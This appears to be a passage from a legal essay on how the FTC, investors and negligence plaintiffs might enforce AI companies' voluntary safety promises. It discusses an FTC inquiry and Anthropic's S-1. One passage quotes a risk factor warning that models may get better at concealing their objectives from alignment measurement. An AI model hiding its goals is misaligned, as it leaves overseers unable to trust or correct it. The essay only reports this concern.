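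If the AI company in the example left "we will not release without safeguard Y" on its website after the release, the FTC could prove the statement false by showing that the filter was missing. If the website instead said "we aim to have safeguard Y", the FTC would have to show that the company was not really trying, perhaps with evidence that nobody was working on the filter. Hedging makes the case harder to prove, but not impossible. The FTC took Twitter's hedged phrase "designed to protect" to imply at least basic precautions.

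The company could instead delete the promise just before the release. The FTC handled a similar case in 2004. Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, had promised not to rent out customers' data without their consent, but it did so anyway and then rewrote its policy to allow it. The FTC treated it as unfair to apply the new policy to data collected under the old one, and Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. An AI company's customers would usually have a weaker complaint, because they can stop using the service when the policy changes, though a business that had signed a long contract because of the old promise would have a stronger one.

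The FTC may find it hardest to prove that the promise mattered to customers. The FTC's presumption helps, but the company can try to rebut it. Someone choosing a chatbot may care more about price and quality than about attacks on other people's computers. A bank or government department might well ask for the framework before buying, so the FTC would have a stronger case if the company had used it in its sales pitch.

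State consumer laws often work in a similar way, and some allow private lawsuits. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, without claiming that the statements had harmed him. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let the case proceed, although Nike had made some of the statements in letters and press releases during a public debate. Nike later settled. In 2004 California's voters tightened the law to require that private plaintiffs have lost money or property, which excludes most critics of AI companies.

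### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. The inquiry became public in September amid scrutiny of security incidents the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). In October the agency confirmed to CBS News that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

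Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays more details from an unnamed person who spoke to Axios. The FTC sent the demands on 14 October. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for privacy policies, marketing materials, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. The agency also planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations. On 26 October it ordered Anthropic's executives to testify, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

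The request for marketing materials fits a deception case, because the FTC would need a public claim to compare with the companies' records. But a demand for documents is not an accusation, and it is not publicly known whether the FTC is examining the safety frameworks. The FTC could also bring an unfairness case, which does not require a broken promise. A practice is "unfair" if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

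### When a broken policy misleads investors

What investors have to prove depends on where the company made the statement. If it was in a press release or annual report, they mainly sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5 and must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the falsehood caused their loss. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter on companies. It covers registration statements, the documents companies file before selling shares to the public. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, and buyers usually do not have to show that they read the document. The company can reduce the damages by showing that the shares fell for other reasons.

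Investors have had little success suing over codes of conduct. Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 2010 after the company found that he had broken its standards of business conduct, partly through inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and a pension fund sued, arguing that the code and the company's ethics statements had misled investors. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a federal appeals court rejected the claim. It called a code of conduct "inherently aspirational", because a code sets out how people should behave and is not a statement that everyone does. The judges also did not want every breach of a company's code to become a securities case.

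The investors in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) had stronger facts and also lost. Cigna, a health insurer, had told them it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules of Medicare, the government's health programme for older people. Its code of ethics stressed integrity. In January 2016 regulators barred Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers, citing a long history of violations. A different appeals court called the statements in the code a "textbook example" of puffery, vague praise that a reasonable investor does not rely on. It found the compliance statements too tentative and generic to mislead, partly because Cigna had described the rules as complicated.

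Claims that somebody can check are riskier for a company. Massey Energy, a coal producer, told investors that it put safety first, and it published accident rates that looked better than the industry average. An explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners in April 2010. Investors alleged that the rates were false and that Massey had concealed serious safety problems. A federal judge let the case go ahead in 2012, and it settled for $265 million.

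Adding "we believe" does not always protect a company either. In *Omnicare* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. A company could be liable if it wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" and left out that its own testers had concluded the opposite.

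"We will not release without safeguard Y" is a promise about the future, so breaking it does not show that it was false when made. Investors would need evidence that the company was already planning to release without the safeguard when it made the promise, or that it repeated the promise after breaking it. "We aim to have safeguard Y" would probably not support a claim, as in *Cigna*, unless the company had already given up on the safeguard. Writing "every model we have released has safeguard Y" would be legally riskier, because a single model released without it would make the statement false.

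### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026) and raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). If false statements in the registration statement accounted for a tenth of what buyers paid, damages could in theory reach about $8 billion, while the largest fine for one violation of California's AI safety law is $1 million. In practice investors would recover less, because they must show that their shares came from that offering and not from earlier shareholders.

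Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal structure on its cover as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. The Hewlett-Packard and Cigna cases suggest that an investor's claim based on that phrase alone would fail. Anthropic also made more specific statements. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), it told investors that it would tie safety evaluations to capability thresholds and regularly publish risk reports and measurable safety plans. These are mostly promises about procedure. An investor could easily show that a report was missing, but a report that disclosed weak safeguards would not break any of these promises.

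The filing also devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. One is that models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place. Another, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, is that Anthropic's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their objectives. Congress excluded initial public offerings from its usual protection for forward-looking statements, but courts still take specific warnings into account. These pages would therefore make it harder for investors to say that Anthropic had promised them safety.

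Anthropic has also made it harder for investors to claim that they relied on a fixed rule. In March 2025 it still introduced the RSP as "a public commitment", but well before the share sale it was calling the policy voluntary, and its board could amend it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic downplays in the filing how much it would give up for safety. In his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will host outside evaluators but will take other steps to pace AI development only if the whole industry does.

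A warning can mislead investors if the harm it describes has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 an appeals court let shareholders sue over this, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The Alphabet case may help explain why Anthropic kept updating its warnings about AI speeding up its own research, until it announced that it had met the RSP's threshold. The RSP did not clearly require such a quick announcement, so outsiders may have heard about it when they did because of the share sale.

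Securities law requires companies to be honest about their plans, but it doesn't require those plans to be safe. A company that openly told investors it would release models without safeguards could comply fully. Investors can also sue over a company's caution. Anthropic's pause on general releases of new advanced models became public twelve days after the company priced its shares. If a company's share price fell on news like that, people who had bought shares might argue that the company had already planned the pause and should have told them.

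### Whether a company's own rules show what reasonable care requires

The hospital in the example may have bought nothing from the AI company and own none of its shares, so its best option is probably to sue for negligence. It would first have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, and courts have not settled when an AI developer owes that duty to strangers harmed by a criminal.

A voluntary promise can help create a duty. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a barge's cargo was damaged after it ran aground near a Coast Guard lighthouse whose light had gone out. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse there, but once it had led ships to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out. A hospital that skipped an extra layer of defence because it trusted the developer's filter could make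 a similar argument, though few victims will have relied on a framework so directly.

If there is a duty, the parties will argue about whether the company's own rules are evidence of what reasonable care requires, and American courts disagree on this. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a police car answering an emergency call collided with another car and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court held that the jury should have been allowed to see the police department's own rules on emergency driving. On this view, a safety rule is evidence of how a careful person would act, but the jury can decide that reasonable care required more than the rule, or less.

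Minnesota's highest court had taken the opposite view in *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), a case about a streetcar accident. It reasoned that an unusually cautious company may demand more of its employees than the law does, and called this "a practice that ought to be encouraged, and not discouraged". If injured people could use such rules against the company, the court reasoned, the company would do better to have no rules at all.

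New York takes a middle position. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a man with Parkinson's disease was returning to his seat in the dark when he fell onto a woman in the audience and injured her. She argued that the opera house had broken its own rules on latecomers. The state's highest court ruled against her and held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

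This protects careful companies, but it works only if the court can tell what reasonable care is without looking at the company's own rule. That is easier for theatres than for AI developers, whose frameworks may be some of the best evidence of good practice in a new field. California's approach therefore seems better for AI cases. The jury would see the framework, and the company could explain that it set itself an unusually high standard. Even if the framework isn't treated as the legal standard, it can be evidence that the company foresaw the danger and thought the safeguard was feasible.

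The Minnesota court worried, much as the court in *Caceres* did, that enforcing voluntary rules would discourage people from writing them. But a company that deletes its rules can still be liable for negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. An appeals court found the tugs unseaworthy anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. An AI company that released a model without a basic filter could lose a negligence suit even if it had never promised one and its competitors had none.

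The hospital would have better evidence in "we will not release without safeguard Y" than in "we aim to have safeguard Y", because the first shows that the company thought the filter was necessary, not just desirable. But in both cases the jury would have to decide whether a careful developer would have released the model without the filter.

The hospital could win that argument and still lose on causation. It would normally have to show that the filter would more likely than not have prevented the attack. It might therefore recover its whole loss if the filter stops 60% of such attempts, but nothing if the filter stops 40%, even though leaving it out would still have made the attack considerably more likely to succeed. The company could also argue that the criminal would have used another model.

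### People these laws protect poorly

Negligence law compensates people only after they are harmed, and a company can pay only what it has. In its S-1, Anthropic warns that even the whole insurance industry may lack "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reports. If a company with $200 billion in assets caused $2 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses. A company that cared only about money would therefore have too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

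The other two bodies of law can apply before a disaster. The FTC can act on a misleading statement alone, and investors can sue once the truth comes out and the share price falls. But these laws protect people as customers or investors, so someone who neither uses an AI company's products nor owns its shares generally has no claim under them over a broken safety promise.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million would have bought about 24,100 Anthropic shares. A wealthy critic could buy that many, but the law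 would still protect any informed and disinterested decision by the directors unless no person of sound judgement would approve it.
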